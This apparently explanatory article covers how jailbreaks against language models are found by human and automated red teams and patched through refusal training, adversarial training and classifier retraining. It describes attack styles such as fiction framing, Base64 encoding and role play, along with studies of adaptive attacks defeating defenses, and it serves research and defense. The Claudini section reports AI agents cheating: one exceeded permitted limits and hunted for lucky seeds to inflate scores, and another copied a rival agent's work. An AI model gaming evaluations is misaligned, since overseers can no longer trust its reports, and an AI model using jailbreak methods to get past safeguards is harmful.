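# Red teaming as a defense against jailbreaks: finding attacks and patching them

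## How does a discovered jailbreak become a patch?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from enormous collections of human writing. Those collections include chemistry textbooks, malicious code and scam messages, so after this first stage of training a model will help with a harmful request about as readily as with a harmless one. Developers then train it further to decline some requests, and many add filters that stop certain questions from reaching the model or certain answers from reaching the user. A jailbreak is an input that defeats these measures and gets the model to produce output they were meant to prevent. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model, by hand or automatically, to find its failures before others do. A patch is any change the developer makes to the model's training or to a filter to block a jailbreak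 that someone has found.

The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty line and rewrite it. It fits language models a little loosely because they have no such line. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets all together. So the developer collects examples of how the model should have responded and trains it further on them, without knowing in advance exactly what other behavior will change.

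Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, which Anthropic's release announcement *Made with Fable 5.1* defines as adversarial instructions hidden within content that a model processes. A third party plants these instructions, for example in a web page or an email that someone's AI assistant might read. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model should therefore respond to an injection by ignoring the planted text and continuing to serve the user, but respond to a jailbreak by declining the user's request.

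### One request through the cycle

Suppose someone asks a model to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and would persuade a pensioner to give up a login code. The model declines when asked plainly. A red teamer then tries to disguise the request by breaking it into innocent-looking pieces, putting it in another language, or setting it inside a piece of fiction. On the fourteenth attempt, which uses fiction, the model writes a scam message that a criminal could send unedited.

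A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether a reply counts as a failure by comparing it with a written policy. A story that says only that a swindler sends "a convincing message" is acceptable, but one that includes the full text of the message is a failure. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output according to a stated judge. The rate means little unless the reader knows which judge was used. One success in fourteen attempts is about 7%, but if a stricter judge also counted three replies that gave partial help, the rate would be about 29%.

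The developer next turns the successful attack into training data. A model learns very little from one transcript, so the developer writes or generates variants with other banks, victims and plots, and pairs each with the response the model should have given. The set also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a fraud trainer asking what warning signs these messages contain, a novelist who wants a scene with a con man, or a pensioner who pastes in a suspicious text and asks if it is real. Without these, the easiest pattern for the model to learn is that any request involving banks and old people is dangerous.

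After the update, the developer tests the model again. They rerun the old attack, preferably along with variants held back from training, and also run a large batch of harmless requests and ordinary tests of ability. A patch that stops the scam but also turns away the worried pensioner has introduced a new failure, which researchers call over-refusal (refusing or blocking harmless requests). If either check goes badly, the developer adjusts the data and trains again. Once both go well, the developer ships the patch and the red teamers start over. These repeated rounds are called the find-and-patch cycle.

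### Refusal training

The most direct patch is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, the developer pairs prompts with example refusals and trains the model to be more likely to give each refusal in response to its prompt. For the scam request, the example might be a refusal followed by an offer to explain how such frauds work.

Preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better, carry more information. Developers can train the model on the pairs directly, or first train a separate scoring model on them and then train the main model to earn high scores. Deep Ganguli and colleagues used such a scorer, called a preference model, in their 2022 red-teaming study at Anthropic. With pairs, developers can rank a refusal that points to help for fraud victims above a curt refusal, and the curt refusal above the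 scam. They can also use pairs to discourage unnecessary refusals. For the novelist's request, the developer marks the written scene as better than the refusal.

### Adversarial training

In refusal training the model sees whatever attacks the red team happened to bring in. Adversarial training puts the search for attacks inside the training process. Researchers worked the method out on image classifiers in the 2010s, and *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes its two nested parts: an inner optimization that looks for the inputs on which the model does worst, and an outer one that updates the model to do better on them. In symbols:

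$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a\in \mathcal{A}(x)} L(\theta, a, y)\right]$$

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- $x$ is a harmful request, such as the one for the scam message, and $y$ is the safe response the developer wants.
- $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the allowed set, meaning all the versions of that request an attacker may send, and $a$ is one of them. The candidates in *JailBound* (2026), for instance, can be handwritten prompts, transformed variants of a seed request, or attacks found by optimization.
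- $L(\theta, a, y)$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model is unlikely to give the safe response. A common choice is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid a)$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$ after reading $a$.
- $\max$ picks the attack in the set with the highest loss, the worst case for the defender.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}$ is the average over request-and-response pairs drawn from a collection $D$.
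- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\min_\theta$ tells the developer to choose the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

In an invented example, the allowed set contains three disguises of the scam request. The model responds safely with probability 0.9 when the request is split into pieces, 0.6 when it is translated and 0.05 when it is presented as fiction. The losses, which are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, are about 0.11, 0.51 and 3.00. The inner step selects the fiction attack, and the outer step trains the model on it until the probability of a safe response reaches 0.8, which lowers the loss to 0.22. If the other two probabilities haven't changed, translation now has the highest loss, so the next round trains on that.

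Training on a fixed list of past attacks solves a different problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a_i, y_i)$$

The $n$ attacks $a_i$ are chosen before training begins and stay the same as the model changes. If the list contains only the fiction attack, the loss drops from 3.00 to 0.22, which leaves little for further training to reduce, but the translated request still succeeds four times in ten. Searching for new attacks during training would have found the translation attack. This search takes a lot of compute because every update may require many trial runs of the model, which is one reason developers still rely on lists. Experiments are needed to determine how well training on past attacks carries over to unfamiliar ones.

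The formula guarantees protection only against the attacks in $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and only if the inner search finds the worst of them. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that a weak search during training leaves the model less robust than it could be, and a weak search during testing makes it seem more robust than it is. For images, the set of attacks is fairly easy to define. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that traditional adversarial training assumes a bounded perturbation, such as a small limit on how much any pixel may change. There is no comparable limit on the ways to phrase a request. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* says language is difficult partly because the space of inputs is vast and diverse, and partly because a model builds its answer piece by piece, so a reply can go wrong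 partway through. One recent response is distributional adversarial training, which samples new harmful prompts and also searches for small changes around each of them.

The objective doesn't measure usefulness, so if every $y$ is a refusal, a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Developers therefore add a second term that rewards good answers to harmless requests. The defense in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) minimizes a weighted sum, with 0.7 on the loss for benign requests and 0.3 on the adversarial loss. No theorem determines these weights, so developers have to judge how much helpfulness to give up for more resistance to attacks.

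### Retraining a safety classifier

A developer can also change the safety classifier instead of the main model. The classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller, that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content. It usually gives each one a score and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests. Retraining the classifier on better examples can improve the scores themselves, so that harmful requests and innocent ones that resemble them score further apart.

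Even a good classifier blocks mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Take a million requests of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. (The rates are made up, but the lopsidedness is typical of any search for rare events.)

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained a classifier. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, a step the company calls a fallback. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They built new training data from the revised rules,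 retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful material and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic was loosening a filter, but tightening one after a jailbreak takes much the same work, usually with far less time to do it.

### The Fable 5 withdrawal

Anthropic had to patch a jailbreak within days of releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organizations that defend computer systems. The underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's classifiers sent cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Red teaming before the launch included an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they find. The bounty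 ran for over 1,000 hours without turning up a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful outputs, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short testing window.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

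Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused a fix and had received no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on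 the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the bypass narrow and objected that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. As evidence that the bypass was minor, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Administration officials, by contrast, had told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

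Anthropic's version is the more specific of the two, and outsiders with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it, but the company had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was assessing what this one technique had unlocked, while Lutnick's letter was about who might gain access to the model's abilities. Someone worried about that could see even a harmless bypass as a sign that the filter would fail elsewhere.

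The patch was a new safety classifier, trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others. Anthropic also reported that the classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

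Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches harmless material. Anthropic had made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch, and it judged that the Amazon bypass fell within it. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

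By September Anthropic had allowed its next model, Fable 5.1, to look for software vulnerabilities, although the filters still redirect requests to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Fable 5.1 would therefore do on request most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so most of those findings no longer counted as jailbreaks. In November Anthropic loosened the restrictions further with Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

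## How do people and language models find jailbreaks?

The find-and-patch cycle can only block attacks that somebody has found. Developers find them by paying people to make the model misbehave, or by having other language models write attempts in bulk. Two studies from 2022 shaped how both methods are used. Both teams had trouble deciding what counted as a successful attack and finding more than a few kinds of attack. Researchers in late 2026 are still working on these problems, although the models in the two studies are obsolete and the reported success rates are out of date.

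### Paying people to attack

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant on topics they chose and tried to "make the AI behave badly". Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and the worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks.

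At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker marked the more harmful one. This gave the attacker two chances to catch a failure. It also produced the preference pairs on which the researchers trained their preference model. That model gives each reply a harmlessness score $s$, which is higher for less harmful replies. In the standard version of this method, the predicted probability that a person finds reply $A$ less harmful than reply $B$ is

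$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A gap of 2 points therefore means the model predicts that people will favor $A$ about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the workers' choices as closely as possible. Ganguli and colleagues left the definition of "harmful" to the workers.

The workers attacked four types of assistant, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

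- The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, just enough to make it reply like an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- With rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, the preference model ranked them, and the worker saw the two least harmful.
- With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the researchers trained the prompted model further so that its replies earned higher scores from the preference model.

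Rejection sampling and RLHF were the patches. The pairs used to build them came from attacks on the largest prompted model, which is why 17,739 of the attacks targeted that model. Workers also attacked the patched models, so the study covers one full cycle of finding attacks, patching the model and attacking it again. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to.

### Which patches worked

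Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack at every size. The researchers had the impression that it often did so by making the models evasive, though they did not measure this in the study. Evasiveness is a plausible side effect of the method, since one of 16 drafts will often be too vague to offend anyone.

The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same prompt had made models less toxic in their earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed list of inputs, which the researchers suggest may be less adversarial than a person who can respond to the model's outputs.

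In the study's best-known result, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three types of model showed no trend with size. The RLHF trend appeared on only one of the two main measures, the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The score is also less independent than the other measure. RLHF had trained the models to maximize the preference model's harmlessness score, so good scores were to be expected, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. They also trained each model with a preference model of the same size, so the data can't separate the effect of a larger assistant from that of a larger preference model. The scores do track the workers' ratings, but loosely. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are easier to patch, and even the patched models gave many harmful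 replies.

The workers' ratings have problems too. On average, workers reported success in about 35% of attempts. The researchers had three other people rate a sample of 1,000 conversations and compared all four ratings using Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. Even with a yes-or-no question, people reading the same transcript often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

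### What the crowd missed

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some used a template that asked for one insult after another. The main results held when the researchers controlled for differences between workers, but statistical controls cannot make up for attacks that nobody tried. For example, the researchers saw no requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Some workers did ask for bomb-making instructions, but the researchers could not know whether those workers were able to tell if the answers would work.

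The most telling gap in the dataset is role play. Anthropic's staff had informally found that the RLHF model would produce harmful output if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but none of the nearly 39,000 attempts in the dataset used this kind of attack. Collecting them cost at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers alone.

### Models that attack models

Earlier in 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues had automated the search for attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher, given a different prompt, also wrote the questions. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller version of Gopher estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The chatbot's only protection was a prompt describing it as respectful and polite, so it was much easier to attack than a model with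 refusal training.

The researchers tried four ways of generating questions. In the simplest, called zero-shot generation, they gave the attacker the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. It wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew offensive replies. In few-shot generation, they put five of those questions into the prompt as examples, favoring ones that had worked. In supervised learning, they trained the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

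The fourth method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive replies. An attacker with only this goal may end up repeating its single best question, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's initial behavior:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{drift}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}}$$

$L$ is the loss that training minimizes. $L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the questions draw more offensive replies, and $L_{\text{drift}}$ grows as the attacker's word choices move away from those of the model it started as. Lowering $\alpha$ weakens the drift penalty. For comparison, the results below include questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset.

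| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, the attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It repeatedly asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question led to offensive answers.

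That result is fine for someone who only wants to break the model, but a developer who wants to patch it learns much less, because training on those questions would mostly teach the chatbot to handle fantasies about invisibility. Zero-shot generation traded success for diversity. It needed about 27 questions for each failure, compared with two or three for the strongest attacker, but the questions that worked also covered embarrassing moments, past mistakes and favorite swear words.

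The automated attacks also differed from the human ones. About 36% of the human adversaries' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Their counts depend on the classifier, however, which was right only 84.5% of the time on labeled conversations, so the true number of failures could be quite different. (And had it found no failures at all, that would have been reassuring only about the kinds of questions tested.)

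Perez and colleagues proposed many fixes but tested none. They suggested blocking certain phrases and removing offensive material from the training data, where one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times. They also suggested training the chatbot to make its bad replies less likely, or training it together with the attacker so that each adapted to the other. They thought training them together might "greatly increase the robustness" of the chatbot.

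### Why attackers narrow

Researchers have since tried training the attacker and defender together. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train either model or both, reports that the attacker's prompts become less varied when the two train together. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with other models. Tava measured variety by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of attacks on the same harmful request. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, the attacker kept about 62% of its original variety, averaged across three runs. Over the same period, its success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

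In Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker lost variety sooner when the defender was left unpatched. Halfway through the experiment, it retained about 50% of its variety, compared with 89% when the defender was also learning. The reward, which counted only success, is therefore a more likely cause of the narrowing than the patches, even though each patch leaves fewer attacks that work. Attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, so the attacker produced more and more of them. Patching the defender presumably slows this down by making the attacker's most common attacks less successful. Tava ran each condition only once, though, and did not test a different reward.

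Other researchers have added variety to the attacker's reward. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which rewards both success and the use of different strategies, finds 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best competing method. It still succeeds on 98.8% of the requests in a standard benchmark within ten attempts, so rewarding variety need not lower success much. The benefit is less dependable in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). In one setup, a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of request and raised it on unfamiliar ones. In another, the same term made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

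### Attackers that learn during the attack

Skilled people still outperform automated search against some defenses, but automated attackers are improving. Most of them keep their parameters fixed while they work on a request, though they may read the target's earlier refusals and try something else. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker during the attack. The attacker makes a batch of attempts, updates its parameters according to how well they did, and tries again, up to 120 attempts in all. It discards these updates before the next request.

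Hu and colleagues tested this on 200 harmful requests, with three starting attackers and four target models. A single attempt succeeded about 8.5% of the time on average. Given 120 attempts, fixed attackers broke 55.9% of the requests and attackers that kept learning broke 72.4%. Learning helped in all 12 pairings of attacker and target. The learning attackers broke between 23% and 69% of the requests that their fixed versions failed to break, depending on the pairing. Some of this gain may come from overcoming the attacker's own refusal training. In both cases that the paper describes in detail, the attacker began by refusing to write an attack.

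The researchers also put safety classifiers in front of one target, Llama-3-8B, and let the attacker learn against the combination. The attacker's success rate fell from 77.5% to between 59% and 63%, depending on the classifier. The attacks did not always work on other models. Only 7.5% of the prompts developed against Llama-3-8B succeeded against gpt-oss-20b.

### What counts as a success

The classifier that judged these attacks had also supplied part of the attacker's reward, much as happened with Anthropic's RLHF models in 2022. To check the results, Hu and colleagues had an unrelated model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge some of the same replies. For one attacker against gpt-oss-20b, the success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5% with learning and from 27.5% to 3.5% without it. Learning still helped against every target, but the measured success rate against gpt-oss-20b depended heavily on the judge.

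Sometimes the judges disagree about which model is more vulnerable too. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated judges from this literature to the same replies from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one type of attack. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama-2. The widely used classifier that Hu and colleagues relied on rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator found little difference between the models.

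Some of these disagreements were plain errors. OpenAI's tool checked only the reply, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, while two others classified it as parody. Wan and colleagues point out that a judge may measure whether the model followed the request or whether the result could hurt anyone, and a silly fake headline can meet one criterion but not the other. Their own human labels came from a single person, so they treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. They recommend that researchers state their criterion, check the judge against a small labeled sample, and consider reporting results from more than one judge.

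### AI agents that invent attack methods

In Red-TTT a model writes the attacks itself, while in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents write the algorithms that generate them. The researchers gave the agents 33 published attack methods, along with their results and a program for scoring new methods. The agents then proposed a method, tested it, studied the result and tried again, largely without human help. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

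One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model used as a safety classifier. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen, the best existing method got a "safe" verdict 47.5% of the time. The best methods from two runs with Claude did so 75% and 80% of the time. Success is easier to define here than harm, because the classifier either returns a "safe" verdict or doesn't. But an attacker who gets past the classifier must still get the model behind it to answer, and this experiment did not test that step.

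The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections. The agents' best methods succeeded in every test, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% of them after tuning. The agents had developed their methods on unrelated models and a different task, so the improvement was not specific to one target. However, the attacks only had to make the model print "Hacked", not do something harmful such as steal someone's data.

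All of these methods need access to the target's internal parameters. Anyone can get this access for models with public weights, but for closed models such as Claude, normally only the developer has it, which gives the developer's red team an advantage. The researchers argue that no claim about a defense is credible unless the defense has survived this kind of automated attack.

The agents mostly combined and tuned ideas from the published methods, and did much worse when they started with only one of them. They also cheated. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the permitted attack length and searched for lucky random seeds. This greatly improved its reported training results but not its results on the requests held back for testing. In another experiment, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked up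 the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

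## Do patched models withstand new attacks?

A patch usually stops the attacks the developer built it from, and it often makes new ones slower to find. It seldom stops an attacker who can study the patched model and keep trying. Researchers therefore distinguish static attacks, which the attacker chooses in advance, from adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the model's defense or replies. Some defenses have stopped nearly all static attacks but failed against almost all adaptive ones.

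### Early measurements

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, measured how much longer attackers need to fool a model after it is patched. In its deliberately simple task, a language model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing injuries that it would let through.

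The researchers retrained the classifier on three batches of successful attacks. Contractors wrote the first batch unaided, and GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks to make the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. With the tool, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 against the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

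Adversarial training had roughly doubled the time attackers needed. But a contractor with the tool beat the final classifier in 26 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes an unaided contractor had needed to beat the original, so the tool canceled most of the gain.

One researcher also rated the remaining failures as milder. The worst of ten sampled attacks on the original classifier mentioned a character's lost hand, while the worst of ten on the final version only implied that someone's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found more blatant injuries, partly because they used different tactics from the contractors. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses predated the retraining.

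Microsoft patched Phi-3, a family of small language models, through what Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) call a "break-fix" cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. A separate red team attacked each candidate model. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses, on average, to prompts the red team had used. Since the red team's findings had guided the patches, this mainly shows that the patches fixed known problems.

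The red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. The model resisted well-known public jailbreaks in all of them, but role play over several turns still drew out hate speech, fake news, and sexual and violent content. (Role play was also what Anthropic's crowdworkers had missed in 2022.)

The Phi-3 models also refused many harmless requests. In one test, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused slightly more of the harmful prompts, 81.5%, but only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse that many harmful prompts without refusing so many harmless ones. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

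### Why new attacks get through

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. Some attacks tell the model to begin its reply with an eager phrase. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. When the researchers changed the eager phrase to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

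The other reason is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so a model may understand requests in a format that never appeared among its refusal examples. GPT-4 could read Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, and it answered some kinds of harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English.

Wei and colleagues built new attacks from these two ideas and tried them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and on over 96% of all the requests tested. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful the answers were to a criminal.

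Developers can reduce mismatched generalization by adding more formats to the safety training, but there are many formats, and attackers can combine them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that techniques a model blocks individually can succeed together. Competing objectives are harder to patch because developers want the model to keep following instructions. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve this, since the conflict lies in what developers train them to do.

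### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

By 2025 researchers had published many defenses with attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 of them and got past most more than 90% of the time. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of adaptive attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use the target's internal parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt will help.
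- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022.
- Search has a model produce variations on promising attacks and keeps the best.
- Human red teaming, in this case, was an online competition with over 500 participants.

Three of the defenses relied on training against attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injections, both failed in 100% of tests against the reinforcement-learning attacker. Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that AI agents later attacked in *Claudini*, had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of static attacks and 96% against adaptive search.

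Only two of the 12 defenses, Circuit Breakers and a protective prompt called RPO, mainly target jailbreaks. The attackers beat RPO 98% of the time. The other ten results concern prompt injections, so they are less direct evidence about jailbreaks.

On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded in every case. A scenario counted as broken if any one of the hundreds of participants broke it, so this does not mean that a typical person outperforms the algorithm.

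Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous budgets. When attacking filters, the automated search received the filter's confidence score, which ordinary users would not normally see. The study deliberately tested only whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure. That is a fair standard for anyone who claims to have stopped jailbreaks, but Redwood's timings are more informative for a developer who only hopes to make jailbreaks slow and expensive.

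### Fixed lists and fresh attacks

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defenses to training on fixed lists of attacks. They argue that a model gains real robustness only from adversarial training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and they did not compare the two kinds of training on language models. Their own result for Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, fits the argument poorly. Its designers trained it with a worst-case objective meant to handle adaptive attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still bypassed it in every test.

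In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) started with an attacker and a target, both based on Llama-3-8B. The target had no prior safety training. In each round the attacker wrote prompts, a classifier judged the target's replies, and both models trained on the results. After three rounds, they ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table gives the attack success rates.

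| Attacker | Original target | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After 1 round | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After 3 rounds | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

A developer who retested the final target with only the original attacker would report a 3% success rate. The newest attacker succeeds 74% of the time, even though it trained only against the previous version of the target.

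The last patch cut the newest attacker's success from 93% to 74%. Training on recent attacks therefore helped somewhat against a stronger attacker, but much less than against attackers whose prompts the target had already seen. The target in this experiment trained on fresh attacks between rounds, and searching for new ones at every training step might have worked better. These results strongly support the warning about fixed tests, but only modestly support the idea that training on fresh attacks solves the problem.

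### Activation consistency training

One recent defense did much better, even though it used a short, fixed list. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) collected about 100 pairs of prompts for each model they defended. Each pair was a plain harmful request and a disguised version that got past the undefended model.

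As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The method trains the model so that its activations after the disguised request match those of the original model after the plain request. It compares them only at the last few tokens before the answer begins, typically about six formatting markers that are identical in both prompts:

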